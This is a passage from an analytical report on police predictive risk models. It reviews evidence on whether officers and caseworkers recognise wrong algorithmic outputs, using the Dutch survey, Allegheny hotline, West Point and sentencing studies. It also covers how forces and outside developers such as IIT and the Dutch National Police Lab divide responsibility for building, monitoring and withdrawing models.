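Interviews by Veale and colleagues describe both over-reliance and under-reliance on models. A modeller in a national justice ministry said that professionals might use an output only when it matched their intuition. In one national policing programme, officers' reactions did not depend on the quality of the predictions. Motorcycle officers happily followed a sequence of predicted high-risk places, but helicopter pilots resented software instructions to turn left. The programme's former leader explained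 that the pilots were used to choosing their own route, while the motorcycle officers said they had joined to catch criminals this way.

Managers differed in how much choice they gave officers. The head of one project let officers choose whichever of the top three predictions they believed in, hoping they would then use the system more. On the advice of its ethics committee, a regional force told staff to work down a ranked list of vulnerable victims in order, although they could always override it using professional judgement. Choosing from three predictions is more pleasant, but it allows officers to follow the model selectively by design. Working down a list makes departures from the model easier to see, because they show up as skipped names.

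### What an override rate means

Override rates can be low when careful officers use a good model or when officers automatically accept a poor model's outputs. In this invented example, officers in each force override 50 of 1,000 outputs. The example assumes that overriding a wrong output always leads to the right decision and overriding a right one always leads to a mistake.

| | Good model, careful officers | Poor model, passive officers |
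|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 300 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that officers correct | 45 | 15 |
| Right outputs that officers spoil | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | 320 |

Both forces could report that officers accept 95% of outputs. But the second force makes 32 times as many wrong decisions as the first, and its overrides do more harm than good, because its officers choose which outputs to override more or less at random.

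A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because officers may be rejecting a bad model or may dislike taking orders.

A police force can measure how much a model influences its officers by recording their forecasts before and after they see the model's, as experiments on advice-taking do. Durham's officers disagreed with HART 44% of the time when they couldn't see its forecast. If they had then seen it and overridden only 5% of forecasts, most of the extra agreement would have come from seeing the model's answer. That wouldn't prove automation bias, since an officer with a worse record than the model should change their mind fairly often, but the force could check later whether officers had been right to do so. VioGén's 95% figure has no blind forecasts to compare it with.

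Police can also break the override rate down by type of case. In the earlier example, a force built a model from reports about couples and then used it for elderly parents. Suppose its officers override the model on 27 of 900 reports about couples and 23 of 100 about parents. The overall rate of 5% looks fine, but the rate is 3% for couples and 23% for parents. The force should ask why, and it can do so months before the outcomes are known. This works only if officers record their overrides and the rules allow overrides in both directions. Under a one-way rule like VioGén's, the override rate would not reveal that a model exaggerated the danger.

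### Does anyone tell the developers?

None of these studies describes an officer telling a model's developers that it didn't fit the cases. The closest example in Durham was a complaint about the computer interface, which was eventually fixed. Making that complaint didn't require understanding the forecasts.

In Spain, a board reviews fatal cases and uses them to improve police procedures, according to *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, the interior ministry's website for VioGén. These reviews could expose a fault in the model, but only after someone has been killed.

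In one national project that Veale and colleagues describe, local intelligence officers corrected the prediction maps with what they knew and discussed them every week with patrol officers and managers. They might say, for instance, that a building's burglary risk had gone down because the local government had just changed the locks. The correction would help the next patrol, but unless someone also passed it to the modellers, the maps could flag the same building again the following week.

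Most of the people who found faults in the models were the modellers themselves. In one trial, the model's accuracy collapsed in the first four weeks. The project's leader thought the patrols were moving crime elsewhere. The team began updating the model every two or three weeks and adding data on where police had been.

A modeller in a regional force found misleading patterns in two models. The force had very few reports of human trafficking until someone in intelligence received a tip and investigators started looking at car washes. After that, the trafficking model predicted trafficking almost only at car washes. In a model of missing-person calls, children seemed to disappear regularly at ten in the evening. The cause was one mother who rang whenever her child was out late, and usually rang back half an hour later to say that everything was fine. The modeller removed her calls by hand.

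The lack of reports from officers may partly reflect whom the researchers talked to and what they asked. Veale and colleagues mainly interviewed people who built or managed models, who would naturally remember the faults they had found themselves. Sandhu and Fussey asked officers about the limits of predictive tools and how they intended to deal with those limits, but not specifically whether they had reported a fault. Some officers probably have reported faults informally, without any record.

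The missing-child fault was easy to find for someone who could read the calls and knew the same woman had made them. Academics outside the police firewall would have seen at most a strange peak at ten o'clock, and only if the police had told them about it.

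## Can people recognise a wrong output, and what helps them?

Field studies seldom show whether an output that an officer rejected was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up the advice themselves, or by studying a real tool that went wrong in a way they can measure afterwards.

### Advice that goes against an officer's judgement

For *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent a survey to about 400 Dutch police officers. Of these, 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses. Each scenario described a crime (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing) and showed a map. A mock AI system gave an invented recommendation for one of two places to cut off the suspects' escape, and the officers then chose between the two. The Dutch police were developing a real system of this kind.

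The researchers had first interviewed officers to learn which place would seem right to them. For the robbery, officers said that offenders almost always escape in fast cars by the highway, so a place near the highway matched their professional judgement and the other place didn't. The survey randomly varied whether the advice matched that judgement and whether it came with a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

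| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgement about 0.38 points more than advice that went against it, but even their trust in the conflicting advice was well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, but their claim that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought is too strong.

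The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by about 28%. On that estimate, the 0.38-point gap in trust alone would raise the share who follow the advice from, say, 70% to 72%, although agreement may also have influenced officers' choices directly.

Explanations made no statistically significant difference to trust, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The results fit anything from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, and a rise of 0.40 would be as large as the effect of agreement. The explanations also gave the officers little new information. The one for the highway, for example, was that robbers often flee that way, which the officers already knew.

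A bigger limitation is that the scenarios had no right answer, so an officer who rejected the less obvious place may have corrected a mistake or ignored good advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of selective adherence than of the ability to recognise errors. Selten and colleagues point out that officers with this habit would correct some faulty outputs but miss any error that matched their prejudice. They also cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which algorithmic advice failed to override decision makers' stereotypes.

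### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a real tool gave researchers a better test. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates the chance of a further report about a child and the chance that the child will be removed from home. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, based on the higher estimate. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

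*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that calculated some scores with history missing because some database queries wrongly returned zeros. The paper compares recalculated scores with those staff had seen up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of flagged calls and 57% of calls flagged only by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at recognising mistaken flags. They were much better at recognising scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

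These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the investigated calls in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Staff also investigated the highest-risk calls about equally often whether the tool displayed the right score or a score more than 12 points too low.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, are more cautious. They found only 41 calls with a mistaken flag. In a sample of that size, an investigation rate of 57% is consistent with a true rate of about 42% to 72%. After they allowed for allegation type, time of year and call-taker, a mistaken flag appeared to make an investigation more likely, but less likely to lead to services. Automation bias would produce both effects, but the sample was too small to settle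 whether it was present.

They also point out that the fault didn't affect calls at random. A false zero hides more about a family with a long history than about a family with none, so calls scored too low may have been riskier in ways that even the corrected score didn't capture.

The approval rule may help explain why staff handled the two kinds of error differently. They could investigate a call with a low score on their own authority, but they had to persuade a supervisor before dropping a flagged one. Someone who recognised a mistaken flag might have decided it wasn't worth arguing, or might have asked and been refused. Both cases would appear in the data as following the flag. A police force that requires approval for overrides should therefore record the operator's own recommendation as well as the final decision.

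Approval could still be sensible if wrongly dropping a case is much worse than wrongly pursuing one. A supervisor may also notice something that the operator missed. But a force that wants to know whether its officers recognise errors in both directions needs to make overrides equally easy in both, at least during a trial.

### Did the staff make the decisions fairer?

Fogliato and colleagues compared what staff did with what the tool would have done alone if it had selected the same number of calls.

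| Share of calls investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The tool didn't change the racial gap in the staff's decisions, but the gap would have been wider if the tool had decided alone. The pattern for poverty was similar. With the tool, staff investigated 58% of calls about children in poorer neighbourhoods and 57% of other calls, whereas the tool alone would have selected 65% and 54%.

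Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff treated the score differently depending on a child's race. The smaller gaps came from other things staff considered, such as what the caller had told them. A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were more accurate. The calculation for the tool alone also used the faulty scores, so a repaired tool might have produced a different gap.

### Two measures of recognition

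A good test has to count both kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can measure how well someone avoids each with a simple fraction:

share of wrong outputs rejected = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

share of right outputs rejected = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

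An officer who can recognise errors will have a higher figure on the first line than on the second. In this invented example, four officers each see 1,000 outputs. Rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a mistake.

| Officer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Mistakes if 100 outputs are wrong | Mistakes if 500 are wrong |
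|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 500 |
| Rejects at random | 30% | 30% | 340 | 500 |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 85 | 225 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 20% | 190 | 150 |

The suspicious officer catches nine in ten wrong outputs, yet makes almost twice as many mistakes as the officer who accepts everything if the model is usually right. Overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if:

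share of wrong outputs rejected / share of right outputs rejected > number of right outputs / number of wrong outputs

With 900 right and 100 wrong outputs, the left side has to be more than 9. It is 12 for the selective officer and 4.5 for the suspicious one. If the model fits so badly that half its outputs are wrong, the left side only has to be more than 1, and the suspicious officer does best. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how well the model fits, which an individual officer may not know.

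How well the Allegheny staff did depends heavily on what counts as a correct flag. Here it meant only that the tool had calculated the score properly. Staff rejected 43% of mistaken flags and about 34% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.3. Correct flags outnumbered mistaken ones by about 22 to 1, so by this definition staff should have accepted every flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the county never expected them to follow every score, because they also had to consider resources, recent investigations and what the caller had said. Some of the correct flags they rejected were probably for calls that didn't need an investigation.

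### When the answer is known

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using a task with a definite answer. People had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

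In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young people in nine countries who had some university education and had done it in 2022. In the easier trials, where the picture had enough detail to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the other group 18.2%. These figures allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI.

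Both figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. Judging by the number of trials, the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. If both groups did as well in the real trials, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

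For the same reason, the experiment gives little evidence about excessive distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all these trials, and call this algorithm aversion. But that figure seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

### Judges and mistaken recommendations

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of Maryland judges who were given recommended sentences based on official guidelines, some of which people had miscalculated. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

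The judges may have recognised that the high recommendations were wrong, or they may have generally preferred shorter sentences and discounted those recommendations without noticing any mistake. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often the same judges discounted correct high recommendations.

Fogliato and colleagues also describe research by Albright (2019) on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after courts introduced a risk tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. Judges also overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides helped widen the racial gap, whereas in Allegheny the other factors staff considered kept the gap narrower than the tool's.

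None of this shows whether the judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. If a judge overrides a low score and keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. Researchers can see more of the opposite mistakes, where a judge overrides a high score and releases someone who then reoffends. Comparing only the visible mistakes would make cautious judges look better than they are.

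Fogliato and colleagues report that risk tools have rarely reduced jail numbers as much as reformers expected, largely because judges differ so much in how often they follow the tools' advice. A forecast of a tool's effects can therefore be badly wrong even if the tool is accurate.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Study | What made an output "wrong" | What people could check it against |
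|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | It went against officers' usual judgement | Their experience and a map |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | It wasn't the score the model should have calculated | The phone call and the original records |
| Kahn and colleagues | It misidentified the aircraft | A picture, for a few seconds |
| Maryland sentencing study | Someone had miscalculated it | The facts of the court case |

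The hotline staff had an unusual advantage because they could open the records and see the true history where the tool had false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good results. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study that fits this explanation, in which store managers improved on automatic stock orders because they considered in-store handling costs that the software left out.

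A model misfit would be harder to recognise, because looking up the records again wouldn't reveal it. When the earlier model of couples scored reports about elderly parents, the score could be far too low even if every input was correct.

Experience may also have helped in Allegheny. Many of the hotline staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives will do as well. A force could test this by comparing how experienced and new officers judge the same past cases, some with a deliberately altered score.

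Whether people can recognise a wrong output also depends on the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with an answer people could find at the time, such as a fault in a cockpit or a diagnosis, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions about the future. A police risk score is usually a prediction, so an officer can't check it by examining the case more closely, and a single outcome can't prove it wrong.

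Research by Green and Chen (2021) suggests that risk tools can also change the criteria people use to make decisions. Fogliato and colleagues, who cite this research, think this may have happened in Allegheny, where staff began investigating more of the highest-risk calls even when the flag was missing. Neither of the two measures would reveal a similar change in an officer who understood a risk score perfectly but started giving risk more weight, and fairness to the suspect less, because the risk was on the screen.

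### Explanations and confidence scores

Police often ask for explanations. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a British agency. The investigators wanted a summary of the reasons for each output, and some wanted a confidence score. One would prefer the tool to indicate when an output was uncertain. These requests are reasonable, but an explanation that people like does not necessarily improve their decisions.

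Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of an AI assistant's choices on 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and picked a hot spot to patrol. They then saw the assistant's choice and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in words, pictures or both. The explanations gave the main factors, a similar past case and the assistant's percentage confidence.

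No version helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the public in about three. The researchers set up the rounds so that the assistant was right in four and the notes were right in five. Someone who always followed the notes would have done better than either group.

Officers who saw both words and pictures reported more trust than the others (61 compared with 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but they didn't make better decisions. With only 12 officers spread over four versions, this result means little by itself, but the much larger public sample showed no improvement in decisions either. Twelve members of the public said they just went with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow.

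The experiment may have been a harsh test because the researchers decided in advance which hot spot was correct, so the explanations may not have contained any clue that the assistant was wrong. Explanations can help when they contain such clues. Selten and colleagues mention research in which explanations helped people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and an experiment in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025) that the effect depends on the person, the task and the organisation. They write that an explanation should ideally give someone grounds to follow advice, reject it or cross-check it.

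Showing a model's inputs might be more useful than giving reasons for its output. Hotline staff saw only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the input values might have helped them detect the fault. "Previous reports: 0" would look odd to someone with a thick file on the family. The researchers also warn that staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file. A police force could try both displays on old cases before choosing one.

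Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Kahn and colleagues told some people that their adviser had been tested extensively and others that testing was still going on. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for the well-tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' reaction makes sense in real life, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser could be wrong, so the label didn't help anyone identify a particular error.

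A confidence percentage from the model could help more, as long as it is calibrated. If the model doesn't fit, its confidence may also be wrong, like the 97.6% in the earlier library example. A warning from a separate diagnostic would be more useful to the officer than the model's confidence.

### Judging first, training and feedback

Asking officers for their own forecasts first, as Durham did, may not improve the final decisions. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. Kahn and colleagues asked everyone for a first answer, and wrong advice still changed many of those answers. Writing down an answer could also make officers more stubborn, which would be a problem if they already favour advice that agrees with them.

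The cadets' results are encouraging about training, but they don't show that training caused them. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and combat decisions, but it also selects them, and they were better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. They also did the task three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues allowed for several of these differences and acknowledge that they can't prove the training worked. In their analysis, people with more knowledge and experience of AI weren't noticeably less likely to follow wrong advice. A general course on how AI works may therefore help police less than practice with wrong outputs from the tool they use.

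Such practice would include feedback. Outcomes in live work come slowly and are often unclear, so a force could give officers a mix of sound old cases and ones with known faults, then tell them afterwards which were faulty. It would have to keep these exercises separate from live decisions and score the sound cases too, or officers could do well by rejecting everything.

Results for individual officers would be imprecise. If an officer rejects 14 of 20 wrong outputs, their true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Results for a whole team would be more reliable, and could show which faults nearly everyone misses.

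Feedback about a model's mistakes can also make people rely on it too little. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people rely less on an algorithm after they see it repeat a mistake, and some avoid algorithms that they know to be more accurate than human judgement. People can also rely too much on a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Officers who use a very good model may need the most practice with bad outputs, because they will see few at work.

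### Time and staff

Fogliato and colleagues report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces automation bias. The hotline staff had time to look at the original records, whereas the cadets had only a few seconds. An officer with two minutes per score may have no practical way to check it, even with good training.

More time to check outputs won't help much if nobody can act on what the checks reveal. Hotline staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the rate stayed the same because the county was already investigating as many calls as its resources allowed. If the number of investigations is fixed, staff who investigate a call with a mistakenly low score must leave another call uninvestigated. None of these experiments varied the number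 of staff, so they don't measure how much extra capacity would improve decisions.

### Recognising a wrong model

These studies mostly test whether people can spot a wrong output in a single case. The Allegheny results suggest that people can do this fairly well without realising that the tool itself has a fault.

Fogliato and colleagues report that, of 10,946 calls, the displayed score was too low for 53%, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Most of the errors were small, and some arose because the records changed after the call. But the tool failed to display a flag for 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had one. Staff investigated many of these calls anyway, which may have made the fault less obvious.

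One officer might not notice that a model doesn't fit, so someone has to combine the overrides from several officers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a model's outputs are wrong when it fits and 30% are wrong when it doesn't. The selective officer from the earlier table, who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, would override about 8% of outputs from the model that fits and 21% from the one that doesn't. In 20 cases, that is one or two overrides compared with about four. Even with the model that fits, about one officer in 16 would make at least four overrides by chance. Over 200 cases from ten officers, the expected totals are about 16 and 43, which are hard to confuse.

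The investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed seemed to expect this division of work. They were willing to check individual outputs, and some were happy to explain their corrections so that the tool could improve. They wanted regular monitoring of the tool as a whole, and one suggested checking it every month or year. Nowack and colleagues assigned this monitoring to a data scientist in their design.

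An experiment on recognising misfit would have to give officers a series of cases, switch partway through to a type of case the model wasn't built for, and record how long they took to report a problem. It would also need a group with no switch, to count false reports.

A planned British master's project, described in the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, comes closer to the work of a plot model. It will show people with police or intelligence experience an ambiguous counter-terrorism case, with or without an AI risk score. It needs at least 120 responses and has no results yet. Because every suspicious sign in the case also has an innocent explanation, the experiment could show how much a score sways people, but not whether they can tell when the score is wrong.

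## How should responsibility be divided between a force and its outside developers?

An officer who suspects that a model doesn't fit can stop using it, but usually can't repair it. The academics who could repair it may never see the case that went wrong. Police and developers therefore need to agree in advance who does what. This table is a proposal for a force with a small in-house team and academic developers outside its firewall.

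| Task | Who can do the work | Who should decide | What police may not know | What developers may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Police and developers together | Chief officer | Whether a model can answer the question | What police will do with the answer |
| Data | In-house team | Head of the in-house team | Which gaps will distort the model | How officers really record events |
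| Design | Developers | Developers choose the method; the force accepts or rejects it | Which assumptions matter most | Whether secret evidence contradicts the assumptions |
| Local adjustment | In-house team | Head of the in-house team | Whether a small change causes errors elsewhere | The adjusted numbers |
| Thresholds | Developers calculate the effect of each option | Senior officer | How many errors each option will cause | How much harm each error does, and how many staff are free |
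| Daily use | Operator | Officer in charge of the case | Whether an odd output is a fault or a rare case | The facts of the case |
| Monitoring | In-house team, using the developers' diagnostics | Someone who didn't build the model | Whether rival explanations fit equally well | Outcomes that police keep secret |
| Repair | In-house team for the tables, developers for the graph | Chief officer's delegate approves the return to use | Why the developers chose the original graph | The exact version that failed |
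| Withdrawal | In-house team | Chief officer, though duty staff can suspend the model | Whether a repair is possible | Who still has old outputs |

The force should set the thresholds, but it can easily leave them to the developers. Suppose the developers calculate that lowering the threshold for a home visit would mean 300 more visits a year and 15 fewer missed cases. They can check the arithmetic, but only the force can decide whether avoiding one missed case is worth 20 extra visits. If nobody discusses the threshold and the developers keep the software's default setting, they have made that decision for the police.

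### A guide written with two police forces

In *RUDI*, Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) offer forces a practical guide to building and maintaining machine-learning models. They developed it with a large English force that had already built a pilot model for ranking suspects. Between June and September 2023, they held four individual and two small-group interviews there with people who had worked on the model.

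They then tried part of the guide with a smaller force that wanted to rank high-harm suspects in domestic abuse cases. Between April and July 2024 they met the force's project team eight times to work on a business case. They also held four individual interviews and three small discussion groups with a total of 12 officers and other police staff.

The guide is named after its four stages:

- **Rationale:** the force brings together people with different skills, defines the problem and writes a business case.
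- **Unification:** the team merges data from separate systems and checks their quality.
- **Development:** the team builds and compares models, tests them for bias, and records its choices on standard forms called data cards and model cards.
- **Implementation:** the team tests how the model fits into daily work, then monitors and updates it.

A team may have to go back to earlier stages several times. Sayer and colleagues want people who did not build the model to review its performance. They also want police and data scientists to talk throughout the project, and cite earlier research in which the two groups rarely or never met.

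Many forces would struggle to staff this, because only a few in the UK have a dedicated data science team and police salaries can't easily compete with those elsewhere. Sayer and colleagues suggest training existing staff or setting up regional centres that each serve a few forces. They prefer in-house models, partly because a force can then keep the model up to date and examine its training data for bias. They cite Durham's HART, which the force couldn't afford to keep refreshing, as one warning about outside help.

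They also warn that forces often underestimate the cost. Besides the model, a force may have to pay for better data entry, cloud storage, training, outside evaluation and enough officers to act on the outputs.

The smaller force tried only the first stage, so the study doesn't show whether forces can follow the other three or whether the guide leads to better models. Most of Sayer and colleagues' evidence about cost and maintenance also comes from earlier publications, not from the two forces. Their advice to write down every decision is still sensible, because it takes little effort and preserves knowledge when staff leave.

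### Chicago had the scores but not the model

In 2012 the Chicago police began using a series of six models to predict who would shoot someone or get shot. The first five were versions of the Strategic Subject List. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) created all six, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The police sent IIT data without names, IIT calculated the scores, and the police matched them to people.

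This was almost the reverse of the Warwick arrangement, in which police run the working model themselves. IIT could calculate a score without knowing whose it was, and the police, who knew who the people were, had no copy of the model.

The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). That version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two counts: the number of homicide victims whom police had arrested with that person, and the number of victims one step further away in the network of joint arrests. In March 2013, after headquarters had adjusted the selection using its own intelligence, district commanders received a list of 426 people.

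Headquarters gave commanders almost no practical guidance on what to do with the list. RAND's researchers held 43 interviews across all 22 districts and found that most commanders had simply told officers to make contact with people on the list. The researchers also observed 48 presentations at police performance meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list.

Over the following year, people on the list were about as likely to become victims of a shooting or murder as similar people who weren't on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on only nine arrests among people on the list, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers searched the list for possible suspects. If that explains the difference, officers were using a forecast of who might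 be killed to decide whom to investigate, which IIT hadn't designed the first version to do.

Later versions predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender, and police found more uses for them. The scores helped decide who got a visit offering social services, but district commanders could also use them as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers included them in arrest reports. By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had a score. A gunshot victim whom police had never arrested didn't get one, because the police had no unique identifier for victims.

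When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, police announced that they were already using version 5. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither RAND nor the police had evaluated versions 2 to 5. IIT had reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people on a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. RAND's figure for version 1 was 6.8% within 12 months, counting victims and people arrested for shootings. The later model may well have been much better, but the two figures cover different periods and may count different things, and the higher one came from the developers.

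Police also left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019. During that time, anyone first arrested after the last calculation had no score, however dangerous their situation. The only training material for commanders described version 3, including a variable that version 5 didn't use. One district commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the data listed 16% as confirmed members.

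In January 2019, police still had no plan for running the model without IIT. The federal funding ended that September, and police retired the model on 1 November. Three weeks later, they told the inspector general that they expected to receive the algorithm from IIT the following week.

Even withdrawing the scores took work. The inspector general recommended removing them from police databases, deleting references to them in standing orders, telling the staff, cutting off other agencies' access, and checking whether officers' other methods could predict who was at risk. The sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received some scores, although senior police staff had said that no outside agency had them.

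Better statistics wouldn't have solved most of these problems, because the police controlled the training, the access and the uses of the scores. But police and IIT could have agreed at the start that the force would receive a working copy of every version. Without a working copy, police who found a misfit in version 5 could have disregarded the scores but not recalculated them.

### The Dutch police laboratory

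The Dutch police have a longer-lasting partnership, in which many people work for both the police and a university. The police established the National Police Lab AI with several universities in January 2019, according to Utrecht University's *Making the Netherlands safer with artificial intelligence*. The lab's scientific director, Bex, writes in *The National Police Lab AI* (2023) that it grew from nine doctoral researchers in computer science and AI to 22, about a third of them from other fields. The lab added specialists in law, media studies and public management so that it could evaluate AI as well as build it.

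*AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024) explains that most of the doctoral researchers also work part-time for the police. A job advertisement on Magnet.me for a related police project at Delft University of Technology put police work at 20% of working time. Utrecht University's *Two new PhD candidates start at AI Labs* reports that a police data researcher also joined the lab in 2025 to study bias in the data that police use to train models.

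One of the lab's tools helps with about 60,000 online fraud complaints a year. It compares each complaint with rules based on Dutch criminal law and police policy, prompts for missing facts, and recommends whether the person should file an official report. Police were still using it in 2024. In an internal evaluation, it was around 90% accurate, measured by agreement with police case workers, so a mistake that both made would count as a success.

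Bex also describes an evaluation of a camera system for catching drivers holding their phones. The police developed the hardware and software in-house to keep control of the system. The evaluation found that many new cars had a sun-blocking film on the windscreen, which made phones harder to detect. It also found that officers who were unsure about a picture sometimes photographed the screen with their own phones and asked a colleague, although the designers had tried to limit how many images the system kept. Developers who never saw the system in use would probably have missed both problems.

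This closeness to daily work is the main advantage over Chicago's arrangement. In Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility*, Bex says that police should take responsibility for AI themselves while working with universities. But he doesn't explain how to divide the individual tasks, or who must repair a faulty tool and how quickly.

A laboratory also can't keep track of every tool a force has. The Dutch police stopped using a separate tool for assessing people's risk of violence after a journalistic investigation. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, a police spokesperson said it was unclear whether officers had still been using it.

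Sharing staff would be harder for a secret plot model. A force could give security clearance to one academic, who could then work inside the firewall and examine the version that failed. But the academic might then be unable to discuss the fault with university colleagues, who may know more about that part of the model.

### Can academics evaluate their own model?

Academics who evaluate their own model have a conflict of interest, because a good result may bring them publications, funding or another contract. Saunders and colleagues contrast two field trials of predictive policing. In one, Mohler et al. (2015), some of whom had developed the software, reported that patrols using its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The other trial found no reduction in property crime. This difference doesn't prove that the developers were biased, because the trials also differed in design,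 and perhaps in how accurate the predictions were and how police acted on them.

Excluding the developers from evaluation would lose useful knowledge, because they know which assumptions are weakest and can often tell whether a strange result comes from the data or the graph. A reasonable compromise is to let them investigate faults while an outside evaluator decides whether the model is good enough to use. The evaluator should choose the measures before seeing the results and must have the current version. RAND's published evaluation was independent, but it covered version 1 and so didn't help Chicago judge version 5.

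People inside a partnership can publish awkward findings. ICAI's *Police AI Lab* lists among the lab's publications the Dutch survey in which officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. However, that finding was about officers, not a flaw in one of the lab's algorithms, so publishing it was a fairly easy test of independence.

The police have a conflict of interest too. A chief officer who has spent millions on a model may not want to hear that it failed, and the in-house team that runs it may not either, so replacing academic evaluators with police staff wouldn't remove the problem.

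### What if the people who understand the model leave?

A force that relies on outside developers can lose its experts when a grant ends or someone changes jobs. Doctoral researchers are especially likely to leave because their posts are temporary. If the Dutch lab's 22 doctoral researchers each stayed four years, five or six would leave every year.

The lab also lost a partner university, the University of Amsterdam, which worked on extracting information from photos, text and video and was a member until September 2024, according to Mondai's *Police AI Lab*. The police, Utrecht and Delft kept the lab going, so having several partners probably made it less fragile.

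In-house experts leave too. Suppose two people understand a model and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any given year. If nobody replaces them, there is a 24% chance that both will have left within three years, compared with 49% if only one person understood the model. But this assumes they leave independently, and if the same grant pays them both, they may leave at the same time.

Documentation reduces this risk only if people other than the developers can use it. Once a year, the in-house team could try to rebuild the model from its documents without contacting the developers, then look for a fault the developers had planted in a test copy. If the team failed, the force would still have time to ask the developers questions.

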